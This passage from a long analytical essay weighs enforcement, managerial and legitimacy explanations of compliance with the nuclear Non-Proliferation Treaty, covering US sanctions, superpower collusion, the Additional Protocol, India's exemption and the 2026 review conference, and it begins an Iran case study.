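Miller argues that this rate is low because the threat works. A government considers the likely penalties before it starts a programme. If it depends heavily on American trade, aid or troops and believes the threat, it never starts, and its restraint isn't counted as a success for sanctions. The governments that go ahead have little to lose or want the bomb very badly, so sanctions are least likely to move them.

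Suppose 40 governments want a bomb, and 30 of them depend on the United States enough for sanctions to outweigh the bomb's value. Of these 30, 28 believe the threat of sanctions and don't start a programme. The other two misjudge the threat and start one, as do the ten governments that don't depend on the United States. Sanctions then stop the two but not the ten. An observer who counts only the cases where sanctions were imposed finds two successes in 12, or 17 percent, although American policy has stopped 30 of the 40 governments.

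But the observer would count the same two successes in 12 if the 28 had never wanted a bomb, so the low success rate is consistent with Miller's argument but does not support it. Miller therefore also compared the periods before and after the threat of sanctions became credible. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the US Congress passed a series of laws that required penalties for states that took certain steps towards a weapon. If the threat deters, dependence on the United States should reduce the chance of starting a programme mainly after these laws made the threat credible. Miller takes 1976 as the dividing line, and the data fit this prediction. According to the article, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s.

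The argument also explains the rare cases in which imposed sanctions succeed. Sanctions can work if a government thought that Washington would not act, as in South Korea and Taiwan, which both began their programmes before Congress passed the laws. They can also work if the penalty is heavier than the government expected, for instance because many countries join in. Miller uses this second condition to explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

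### Taiwan and Pakistan

Taiwan is one of the three successes. Its government began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and continued after ratifying the NPT in 1970. It depended on the United States for weapons and protection, and it gave way when Washington pressed it in the later 1970s. American officials had to intervene again in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected with information about the programme. Taiwan then shut down its main research reactor. It never got a bomb, but neither the treaty nor the first American threat ended the government's interest in one.

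The political scientist Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, questions Miller's reading of Taiwan. He generally judges whether a threat was credible by whether the target obeyed it. Taiwan's leaders may have believed the earlier threats and continued their nuclear work anyway, because they expected the United States to abandon them whatever they did, or because they thought they could keep it secret. Miller agrees that more records from inside the target governments would have improved the book, but few are available.

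Pakistan started its programme in the early 1970s and never joined the NPT. American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 failed to stop the programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to resist the occupation, so the Carter and Reagan administrations set the nuclear issue aside and gave Pakistan military aid. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

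Miller denies that this shows a weak commitment to nonproliferation, since Washington had an urgent reason to put Afghanistan first. The historian Jayita Sarkar replies that if American strategic interests always decide whether the policy applies, the policy is selective in practice. Her objection matters more for a theory of deterrence, because a government considering a bomb needs to know whether it will face sanctions, and the threat is no stronger when Washington has a good reason to waive them.

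Aid also failed to stop Pakistan. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, argues that an offer of aid resembles a sanction in reverse, so it should work under similar conditions. The aid must be valuable, and the recipient must believe it will get the aid only if it gives up the programme. Pakistan expected the aid either way. Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have succeeded.

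The two cases fit Miller's theory, but they don't isolate the effect of sanctions. Taiwan belonged to the treaty, relied on American protection and lacked the importance that Pakistan had in the Afghan war. Pakistan also had a hostile neighbour that had just tested a nuclear device.

### Pressure from the superpowers

A powerful ally can threaten to withdraw its protection as well as its money. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States used this threat against West Germany. He finds that West German leaders doubted American nuclear protection and wanted a nuclear force of their own, but gave up the idea because the United States threatened to abandon them militarily if they pursued it. The usual explanation is instead that American protection made a West German bomb unnecessary. A threat to withdraw protection works only if the ally relies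 on that protection and expects to keep it by complying. An ally that expects to lose it anyway has more reason to build a bomb.

West Germany does not fit Miller's timing well, because most of this pressure came in the 1960s, before Congress passed the sanctions laws. A president could evidently make a credible threat to a close ally without those laws. Miller's statistics describe a pattern across many countries, so both accounts could be right.

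The United States could not restrain everyone, since the Soviet Union had its own allies. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers worked together to keep nuclear weapons from allies and enemies alike. Each might have liked to arm a few allies, but if the United States helped its allies get nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would do the same. Neither side would gain much, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed their protection. The superpowers therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they were better off if both held back.

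American officials did worry about Soviet reactions. President Kennedy feared that an Israeli reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb. A committee that President Johnson set up after China's nuclear test concluded that the United States could prevent proliferation only with Soviet cooperation.

Miller instead argues that American policy changed because the Chinese and Indian tests convinced Washington that each new nuclear state would lead others to follow. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that India probably would not respond to a Chinese test with a weapons programme. After the test in 1964, they thought the chances were better than even that it would. Coe reasonably objects that the United States stopped most other states from getting the bomb even after China, Israel and India had it, so the pressure to follow new nuclear states can't have been very strong.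 Coe thinks the Soviet reaction better explains why Washington didn't simply arm its friends and stop everyone else.

Miller replies that Coe and Vaynman exaggerate the importance of France, whose bomb in 1960 made it more independent of Washington. He notes that the United States dropped its plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, the main obstacle to agreeing the NPT with Moscow, only after the Chinese test. This is a fair criticism of their history, but it doesn't refute their logic. They have more difficulty explaining why the treaty kept gaining support after the Cold War. As CSIS observes, China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after it ended, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, when the Soviet Union, one of the two colluding powers, no longer existed. Something besides superpower pressure has therefore helped to sustain the regime, even though that pressure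 may have created it.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The treaty came into force in 1970, India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in 1975 to agree on limits on sales. The American sanctions laws followed almost immediately. With so many changes in a few years, a study that finds less proliferation afterwards may attribute the decline to the wrong one.

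In one of Miller's statistical models, treaty membership and dependence on the United States both significantly reduced the odds of pursuing a bomb. Fuhrmann finds this reassuring, but notes that a treaty can also affect states that never join it, by changing what everyone expects. He suggests testing for a separate change in 1970, though this might not work because the periods after 1970 and after 1976 overlap almost completely. Some of the effect that Miller attributes to American law may therefore be due to the treaty.

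Miller looks at the short period after the treaty existed but before most of the sanctions laws were passed. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, so he concludes that the treaty alone was not enough. However, by the usual dating, none of the four had ratified the treaty when its programme began. These cases suggest that the treaty's mere existence did little to deter outsiders, but they are almost no evidence of whether joining restrains a member.

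Export controls are another possible explanation. Macdonald notes that the exporters' agreement, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, appeared at about the same time as the sanctions laws. Miller answers that no country firmly aligned with the United States has begun a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. Export controls should have hindered allies and non-allies alike, especially as the Soviet Union belonged to the suppliers' group, whereas the threat of American sanctions should mainly affect states that depend on the United States. This is his best argument against the export-control explanation, but it is weaker against the possibility that allies felt safer under American protection and so needed a bomb less, although many of them had that protection before 1976 too.

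Sarkar thinks American policy looks much less successful when suppliers are considered. In the 1970s European governments and companies were eager to sell nuclear technology, much of it with both civilian and military uses, and the United States struggled to stop them. Miller concedes the point for that decade. Before 1980, European allies exported technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium to seven places, including Pakistan, Iraq and Taiwan. He finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer after 1980. Washington had threatened suppliers as well as buyers, so the improvement may be partly due to American pressure. If so, it makes little sense to treat export controls and sanctions as rivals.

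The evidence also does little to distinguish fear of sanctions from acceptance of the norm against nuclear weapons. Miller argues that states dependent on the United States have more to lose from sanctions, but also that they are more sensitive to the norms it promotes. If such a state gives up the idea of a bomb, its government may be worried about losing aid, or it may believe that decent states don't build such weapons. The statistical result is therefore consistent with both enforcement and legitimacy theories.

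### Breaches that others can see and punish

The treaty and the threat of sanctions may do more to keep states from seeking nuclear weapons together than either would alone. In repeated-game terms, safeguards can speed up the discovery of violations, and the United States and its partners can punish them.

No state has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS. North Korea left the treaty before its first test. Inspectors have supplied information that other governments used to justify sanctions, and have checked whether a state had given up its programme, as they did in Libya after 2003. The regime therefore combines the inspections of managerial theory with the penalties of enforcement theory.

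Membership also makes punishment easier to organise. Fuhrmann expects broad international sanctions to be more likely when a treaty clearly defines what a state may not do. Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist who studies the regime, finds that governments deciding whether to punish a violator look at which other treaties it belongs to. Kaplow (2015) argues that these memberships reveal the state's attitude to nonproliferation, which helps other governments judge whether punishment is likely to succeed and what they would lose by imposing it. If he is right, even a treaty that only screens its members helps with enforcement, because the screening gives governments this information.

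Civilian nuclear power, which the treaty promises to its members, may work in a similar way. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek a bomb or, if they sought one, to succeed. Many analysts have feared that these programmes spread the means to make weapons, since they train scientists, produce plutonium and give a government cover for buying sensitive equipment. Miller argues that they also attract foreign intelligence agencies, which can watch the reactors and the purchases from abroad, and give a government more to lose from sanctions. But there have been so few weapons programmes to study that a real effect could go undetected, and other studies have found that states receiving more civilian nuclear cooperation are more likely to pursue weapons.

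Visible compliance can reassure governments as well as deter them. Kaplow argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) that states use the regime's record to judge whether others are likely to cheat. Years with few violations make a government more willing to comply, and widespread cheating would make it more likely to cheat too. He supports this with statistical tests on members' weapons programmes and the history of Japan, which has considered a bomb at various times. His argument resembles Levi's account of taxpayers, who pay as long as enough others do.

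This reassurance can also make the estimates understate the treaty's effect. If one state's membership calms a neighbour that has not joined, the treaty lowers the risk for both, but a comparison between the two misses the neighbour's share of the benefit.

The mechanism fails when nobody detects a breach or when those who detect it stay silent. The IAEA largely missed a reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. The United States has sometimes concealed what it knew about another state's nuclear work when it thought publicity would weaken the rules. This secrecy may help contain one programme, but it misleads other members about how well the regime is working.

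### Exemptions, and sanctions that never end

Sarkar lists several states besides Pakistan that escaped pressure. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. President Carter later used waivers to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India despite a stricter export law of 1978. Washington also said nothing publicly about a suspected South African nuclear test in 1979, allegedly carried out with Israeli help. Miller accepts that the United States has never enforced nonproliferation equally everywhere, but maintains that its policy changed a great deal after 1964. Washington had rarely threatened sanctions before then, and had considered helping France get nuclear weapons, but afterwards it threatened even close allies with sanctions.

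The exemptions narrow the claim that sanctions deter, but don't refute it. A state that the United States badly needs for some other purpose has less to fear from sanctions than one would expect from its trade and aid figures. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States had waived nearly all of its new sanctions on them by the end of that year.

Sanctions can also fail because the target sees no way to end them. A threat works only if the state expects to be better off by complying. Miller examines this condition in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war but remained under crippling sanctions, and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that year in return for sanctions relief and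 informal assurances about its security. In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The United States also repeatedly delayed benefits it had promised North Korea, and in 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying.

In a repeated game, a state deciding whether to stop cheating compares the penalty for continuing with what it expects after stopping. If it expects the same penalty either way, the penalty has no effect on its decision, however severe it is. These four governments were all American adversaries, and their disputes with Washington went beyond nuclear weapons. This made sanctions relief hard to deliver, because ending the nuclear programme did not end the other disputes.

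Miller suggests that presidents consult Congress more closely before making such deals, perhaps by letting it vote to disapprove them, so that the next administration has less reason to reverse them. He also proposes government credits and guarantees for exports to countries where sanctions have just been lifted, because private companies may hesitate to return. He thinks Washington may sometimes have to lift sanctions it imposed for reasons other than nuclear weapons. That would strengthen the incentive to give up a bomb but weaken the pressure to change the other behavior the sanctions targeted.

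Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, think that American promises and threats are both weakening. Republicans and Democrats now disagree so sharply about arms control that other governments doubt whether a deal will survive the next election. China's rise also gives states under American sanctions another market and source of investment. On one common index of national capability, China's share of the world total rose from 11 percent in 1989 to 23 percent in 2016, while the American share fell from 15 to 13 percent. The index measures resources for fighting a conventional war, so it is only a rough guide to economic pressure. Anderson and colleagues expect American control of financial networks to last longer than other kinds of leverage. *Durable Institution Under Fire* similarly finds that the regime, including its enforcement, has relied largely on a world with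 one or two dominant powers.

Anderson and colleagues don't predict a wave of new nuclear states, because governments have many other reasons to go without a bomb. They expect the United States to give up more to secure restraint and to get less of it. American companies supplied four of the 33 power reactors that foreign suppliers had begun building since 2000, and Chinese and Russian companies supplied nineteen. When the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium but had to settle for a non-binding statement, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions.

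## Does resentment of an unequal treaty weaken compliance?

If American threats are losing force, the NPT depends more on whether its members want to keep it, and many of them think it treats them unfairly. The legitimacy theory predicts that other states will comply less when the nuclear powers neglect disarmament and exempt their friends from the rules.

A member that resents the treaty could break its core promise and seek a bomb, or it could keep that promise but refuse new burdens, such as stricter inspections, and do little to help punish states that cheat. Seeking a bomb is expensive and dangerous, and may lead a neighbour to do the same. Refusing a voluntary inspection agreement breaks no rule and has few consequences. Resentment might therefore be too weak to make a member seek a bomb but strong enough to make it less cooperative on inspections and punishment.

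*Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Tannenwald 2013) sets out the complaints of non-nuclear-weapon states. Some states have nuclear weapons or an ally's protection, while the rest must rely on law and norms. The IAEA checks that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons, but nobody checks disarmament, and the nuclear powers have firmly rejected proposals to change this. Inspections are compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states but voluntary for the five nuclear powers, which open only a tiny fraction of their plants to inspectors. The right to peaceful nuclear technology also seems to be shrinking, as supplier countries press others not to enrich uranium. Tannenwald thinks that members could tolerate the inequality while it looked temporary, but that many now suspect it is permanent.

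Conservative critics of arms control call these complaints a cynical excuse for seeking dangerous technology. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in a bomb make the same complaints. That is a good answer to the charge of hiding weapons programmes, but a government can have other reasons to complain. Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics* finds that some states that pressed hard for disarmament during the NPT negotiations also had nuclear ambitions. It still describes the sense of injustice as acute and warns that calling these states' bluff could damage the treaty.

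### The promise not to build weapons

If disarmament encourages restraint, proliferation should be lower when the American arsenal is smaller. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested this with data on the size of the arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He found no evidence that it was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to states without them, or how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. The result held when he measured American nuclear weapons in other ways and when he examined parts of the data separately. Kroenig concludes that security, economic and political factors drive these decisions, and that American nuclear posture has little if any influence on them.

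The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarised the view that the United States has been cutting its nuclear forces since the 1960s with no sign that this reduced proliferation, and that the NPT was made when American nuclear capacity was at a peak.

One limit of the test is that the American arsenal has only one size in any year, so the data contain about 67 values of the supposed cause, however many countries they cover. Much else changed over those years, including the end of the Cold War and the introduction of American sanctions laws. The NPT was not in force for the first 25 of those years, so no state could resent a broken promise under it.

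Warhead counts may also be the wrong measure of disarmament progress. In the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Jeffrey Knopf argues that non-nuclear-weapon states care less about numbers than about signs that the nuclear powers intend to give up their weapons one day, such as ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests. Tannenwald gives the example of the Obama administration, which ratified the New START treaty, modestly reducing American and Russian weapons, while committing itself to an expensive modernisation of the American arsenal. A foreign official could reasonably have concluded that the United States meant to keep its remaining warheads indefinitely, even as their number fell.

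The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, argues that further cuts would show American commitment to the NPT, and that the treaty's legitimacy rests largely on the bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear members. This argument assumes the connection that Kroenig did not find. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) looked beyond arsenal size and reported little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies affect the spread of weapons. That could mean the effect is small, or that few researchers have looked for it.

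*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) gives the fullest account of how disarmament might influence other states. It sorts the arguments on both sides under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. Some describe a direct link, in which a nuclear power's conduct leads another state to seek a bomb. Others describe an indirect link, in which states disappointed by the lack of disarmament stop helping to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for someone else to get a bomb. Sceptics usually argue that there is no link, but a few fear a reverse link, because allies might want their own weapons if the United States disarmed and could no longer protect them.

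Knopf finds that none of these arguments holds everywhere. For example, sceptics say states worry about regional rivals and not about the distant nuclear powers, but a regional rival can be a nuclear power. Indian officials and commentators often cite China's weapons as a reason India needed its own. Knopf infers that some link probably exists and that its strength varies with circumstances.

That inference is weaker than it sounds. An argument could apply to some state without any government having acted on it, so a list of possible causes mainly shows what to test. The Indian example also concerns a threat rather than a broken promise, and enforcement theorists can easily explain it. The link Knopf considers most potent does involve fairness, but it leads states to withhold cooperation, not to build bombs. He expects even a renewed commitment to disarmament to have only a modest effect.

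If resentment weakens compliance, compliance should have weakened after the Cold War. According to Tannenwald, the non-nuclear-weapon states grew impatient then because the special circumstances that had excused the inequality were gone. Yet in the 1990s, as Scheinman (2021) recounts, members extended the NPT indefinitely, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, and South Africa joined the treaty after dismantling the weapons it had built in secret. In 2005 the United States and other nuclear powers refused to acknowledge thirteen steps towards disarmament that they had accepted five years earlier. No country that was a non-nuclear-weapon member in 2005 has built a bomb since.

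This counts against the prediction only if resentment increased. *Is the NPT unraveling?* (Barnum and Lo 2020) used a computer program to place governments' statements at the treaty's review conferences on a scale, based on their wording, from an emphasis on nonproliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. It found little evidence that nuclear and non-nuclear states were moving apart. States could still grow angrier without moving apart on this scale, since a government can repeat the same demand with less and less patience. But if members have been about equally dissatisfied throughout, their mostly good compliance does not show what they would do if dissatisfaction grew.

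### Stricter inspections

The Additional Protocol is a better test of resentment's effects, because a state can lawfully refuse it. By the end of 2024, 137 of the world's 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. IAEA figures in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* put the number with only the agreement at 45.

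Nearly three-quarters of these states have accepted an extra duty under a treaty that many of them call unfair. But many have little or no nuclear industry, and the protocol requires little of them. Refusals by states with larger programmes are more informative. Brazil had not signed by May 2024, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership* (2021), which is kept up to date. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) does not list Argentina, and it shows that Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024.

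The nuclear powers have argued that acceptance of the Additional Protocol should be a key measure of a state's commitment to the NPT. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) reports that some non-nuclear-weapon states reply that existing safeguards are sufficient and the protocol is an unnecessary burden. This objection is about burden and need, and a state could also raise it against an equal treaty.

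Brazil has given a reason that is more clearly about fairness. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in April 2013 that a review of the treaty succeeds if it helps to reduce "the basic asymmetry inherent in the NPT", and that members should avoid anything that increases it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil also opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards. But Brazil would have reasons to limit inspections even if it did not care about equality. It enriches uranium, and Tannenwald notes that inspections can expose commercial secrets. Its navy is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

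Commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Germany, the Netherlands and Japan also enrich uranium and have accepted the protocol. All three have American protection, though, so they may feel the inequality less, or be more anxious to please Washington.

Comparing states with the same grievance is more useful. The New Agenda Coalition, which presses the nuclear powers to disarm, consists of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Four of the six have accepted the protocol, and South Africa wants every state to do so, as long as it remains voluntary. Brazil, which has an enrichment plant and a submarine programme, and Egypt, which has a nuclear-armed neighbour outside the treaty, refuse. A sense of unfairness was evidently not enough to make the other four refuse, but it may have been decisive in Brazil and Egypt, which also had other reasons to do so.

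Egypt's complaint is mainly about Israel. At the 1995 conference that extended the NPT indefinitely, Arab states agreed to let the extension pass without a vote only after the conference called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty. In 2010 members promised to hold a meeting in 2012 on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The organisers postponed it, and in April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in protest. Egypt's ambassador said the country could not be expected to keep honouring its concessions if others did not deliver theirs, but Egypt stayed in the treaty.

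Fairness is hard to separate from security here because Israel's arsenal is both an exception to the rules and a possible danger to Egypt. Refusing to sign the protocol is also a way to bargain. If Israel joined the NPT and Egypt then signed, that would be consistent with Egypt having resented the double standard or having held out for a better deal.

### Limits on enrichment

The same plants can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, so many arms control specialists want fewer countries to have them. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium or separate plutonium, in return for nuclear trade. Supporters called this the "gold standard" for later agreements. Tannenwald writes that to many non-nuclear-weapon states, it looked as though countries that already had the technology were now denying it to everyone else.

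Argentina's president, Cristina Kirchner, announced in 2010 that the country would reopen an old enrichment plant, and called enrichment a right it should never have given up. South Korea, which had been embarrassed by its secret experiments a few years earlier, wanted the United States to lift a ban on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Its leaders thought it deeply unfair that Washington allowed Japan, another close ally, to do both. Seoul and Washington failed to agree by April 2013 and postponed their deadline.

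South Korea also wanted to become a major nuclear exporter, so it had a clear commercial interest as well as a sense of injury. It resented being treated worse than Japan, which has no nuclear weapons either, more than it resented the lack of disarmament. If the United States had dismantled its whole arsenal and still treated Japan better, the grievance would have remained. This supports the legitimacy theory's claim about treating like cases alike more than its claim about the nuclear powers' broken promise to disarm.

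Some of the resistance may itself breach the bargain. Scott Sagan argues that the duty to work for disarmament in good faith applies to non-nuclear-weapon states too, and that they should meet it by negotiating international control of enrichment and reprocessing. A world without nuclear weapons would presumably need such controls, since any country with enrichment or reprocessing plants could build a bomb quickly. But a state that expects the nuclear powers to keep their weapons has little reason to give up its own plants first.

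Tannenwald calls the evidence "strong" that states refuse such measures because they seem unfair, not because they would fail to work. She may well be right that unfairness is the better explanation of the two, but a government can think a measure fair and effective and still refuse it because it would lose money. She accepts that security and economic interests may play a part. Most of her evidence comes from diplomats' public statements, and diplomats may cite injustice when the real concern is lost sales because it is a more dignified complaint.

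### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, later barred sales of nuclear goods to states outside the treaty, such as India. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open nuclear trade with India if it separated its civilian plants from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones. The group approved an exemption in September 2008, which allowed India to buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and building more.

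The exemption does badly on coherence, one of the four properties that Franck thinks encourage states to comply with a rule. Coherence requires an exception to rest on a general principle. Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and did not get it, so the exemption is hard to defend as an offer open to any outsider that made India's concessions and accepted inspections. According to Tannenwald, Washington mainly wanted business for the American nuclear industry and closer ties with India. Others supported the deal on principle. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, favoured it because it brought more plants under inspection, and Indian leaders thought it corrected an old injustice.

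Critics feared that the nuclear deal with India would teach other states that some proliferation is acceptable and that staying outside the treaty is advantageous. If states had drawn that lesson, some members should have left the treaty or at least tried to follow India's example. No member left between the deal and the 2026 review conference. The treaty had 191 parties in June 2025 (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*), and no member has acquired a bomb since India's exemption.

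Eighteen years without a member getting the bomb is only limited evidence that the exemption did no harm, because new nuclear states are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the exemption one member would get the bomb every 20 years on average, at random. The chance of seeing none in 18 years would be 41 percent. If the exemption had doubled the risk, the chance would still be 17 percent. The record therefore makes a doubling less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is better evidence against the forecast that membership would collapse, because many governments could have left and none did.

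States also continued to accept new burdens. Albania, Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Bolivia brought Additional Protocols into force after 2008. None of them has much of a nuclear industry to inspect, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how larger countries would act.

The clearest damage occurred outside the treaty. Pakistan refused to let the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs, and it cited the "discriminatory" exemption as the reason. But its delegate also complained that India could build a larger stockpile and threaten Pakistan's security, which would worry even a state with no interest in fairness. Still, the exemption gave Pakistan a new reason to block the talks, or at least a respectable excuse, and blocking them set back nonproliferation.

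### The review conference of 2026

Delegates from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, but left without an agreed document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, never put the final draft forward for adoption. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Viet then asked for agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that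 too.

Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that all three failures involved a regional quarrel. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia blocked the 2022 one over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Nuclear powers were at the centre of each deadlock, protecting themselves or their friends, so the failures should not be counted as three rebellions by the non-nuclear majority.

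That majority had many reasons to rebel in 2026. The APLN's *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* follows the conference text through four drafts. An early draft expressed concern about "any use" of nuclear weapons, but the last mentioned only "nuclear war". The wording on disarmament action weakened from "urge" to "call on". The nuclear powers would not plainly reaffirm the commitment they had made in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. Mexico protested that the new wording trivialised the use of nuclear weapons, and the New Agenda Coalition objected to making disarmament depend on security conditions. OpenCanada adds that the nuclear powers ignored sustained demands to account for what they had done about disarmament.

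Most non-nuclear-weapon states were nevertheless prepared to accept the final draft. Emmanuelle Maitre reports in the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) that a large majority explicitly supported the treaty throughout, and that the non-aligned states and the New Agenda Coalition made significant concessions in the hope of a deal. Mexico said in closing that the failure of the conference was not a failure of the treaty. A simple reading of the legitimacy theory implies that these states should have been the first to walk away.

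The document would have imposed few new duties, so it was easy for them to support. A sceptic who discounts their complaints as talk should therefore discount their praise too. Maitre also noticed signs of disengagement. Delegations were smaller and less senior than usual, and only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. Tired diplomats may keep endorsing a treaty while their governments put less and less effort into it.

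Resentment was also not the main obstacle to criticising North Korea. In 2026 Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the text to call on North Korea to abandon its weapons. Russia, which had its own reasons to shield North Korea, had the passage removed. Tannenwald had argued in 2013 that anger about double standards made non-nuclear-weapon states reluctant to press violators, but in this case a nuclear power did more to weaken enforcement than they did.

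Many governments have also expressed their frustration through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone who joins. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), 101 states have signed or joined it, none of them nuclear powers. These states responded to an unequal treaty by promising again, this time on equal terms, to forgo nuclear weapons.

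### Keeping the ban and refusing the extras

The prediction that resentment leads members to seek nuclear weapons has very little support. Kroenig's test is too coarse to rule out a small effect, but nobody has identified a member that began a weapons programme because the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The prediction about new burdens holds in a modest form. Unfairness probably makes some states slower to accept stricter rules and leads them to demand more in return, particularly when they also have commercial or military reasons to refuse. It is hard to tell how much of any refusal is due to resentment alone.

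Enforcement theorists can explain this pattern easily. A member that abandoned the ban would risk sanctions and might set off an arms race with its neighbours, so anger at Washington or Moscow is a poor reason to leave. Refusing a protocol carries no such danger. Legitimacy theorists can explain the pattern too, if they give up the idea that the ban binds members only while the nuclear powers keep their side of the bargain. Governments may have come to think that building a bomb is wrong whatever the nuclear powers do, and still see no duty to accept further limits from them.

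Neither explanation guarantees that the pattern will last. A few members, such as North Korea and Syria, have secretly pursued weapons since the Cold War, but the great majority have kept the ban. They did so during decades when the two largest arsenals were mostly shrinking. New START expired in February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range weapons without binding limits for the first time in over fifty years, and China has been adding about a hundred warheads a year since 2023.

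## Iran from 2003 to 2026 as a test of the three theories

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. It has hidden enrichment work from inspectors, accepted unusually strict inspections, enriched uranium to just short of weapons grade, and come under attack from two nuclear-armed states, all without leaving the treaty. Following one country over time reduces the selection problem in comparing members with outsiders. Iran's geography, its main rivals and, until 2026, its supreme leader stayed the same while the penalties, rewards and treatment it received changed a great deal. But a single country has few turning points, and several things usually changed at each one.

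### Concealment and the first talks

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it in secret was not clearly a breach, because the rule Iran then followed required a state to give design details of a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Managerial theorists expect poorly written rules like this one to cause trouble. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version that required notice as soon as a government decided to build.

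The rest of what inspectors found is much harder to blame on drafting, because Iran's efforts to hide its centrifuge tests show that it knew what it was supposed to declare. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA. It had used a little of this to test centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at a workshop in Tehran. It denied the tests, refused for months to let inspectors take samples there, and refurbished the building before allowing it. In November 2003 the agency reported that the centrifuge programme had been running for 18 years.

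In October 2003, after talks with Britain, France and Germany, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. Managerial theorists can claim this as a success for persistent questioning. Inspectors also came to accept one of Iran's excuses, that most of the highly enriched uranium particles they had found came from contaminated second-hand parts. But American troops had just overthrown neighbouring Iraq's government, and the talks spared Iran a referral to the Security Council. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. If they are right, Iran stopped the programme when exposure and attack both looked most likely, which favours the enforcement theory.

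The talks broke down in 2005. The Europeans wanted a permanent end to enrichment, and Iran insisted that the treaty gave it the same right to peaceful technology as any other member. By then the two sides were arguing less about hidden material than about how far a state that had broken the rules could still claim equal treatment.

### Sanctions, and more centrifuges

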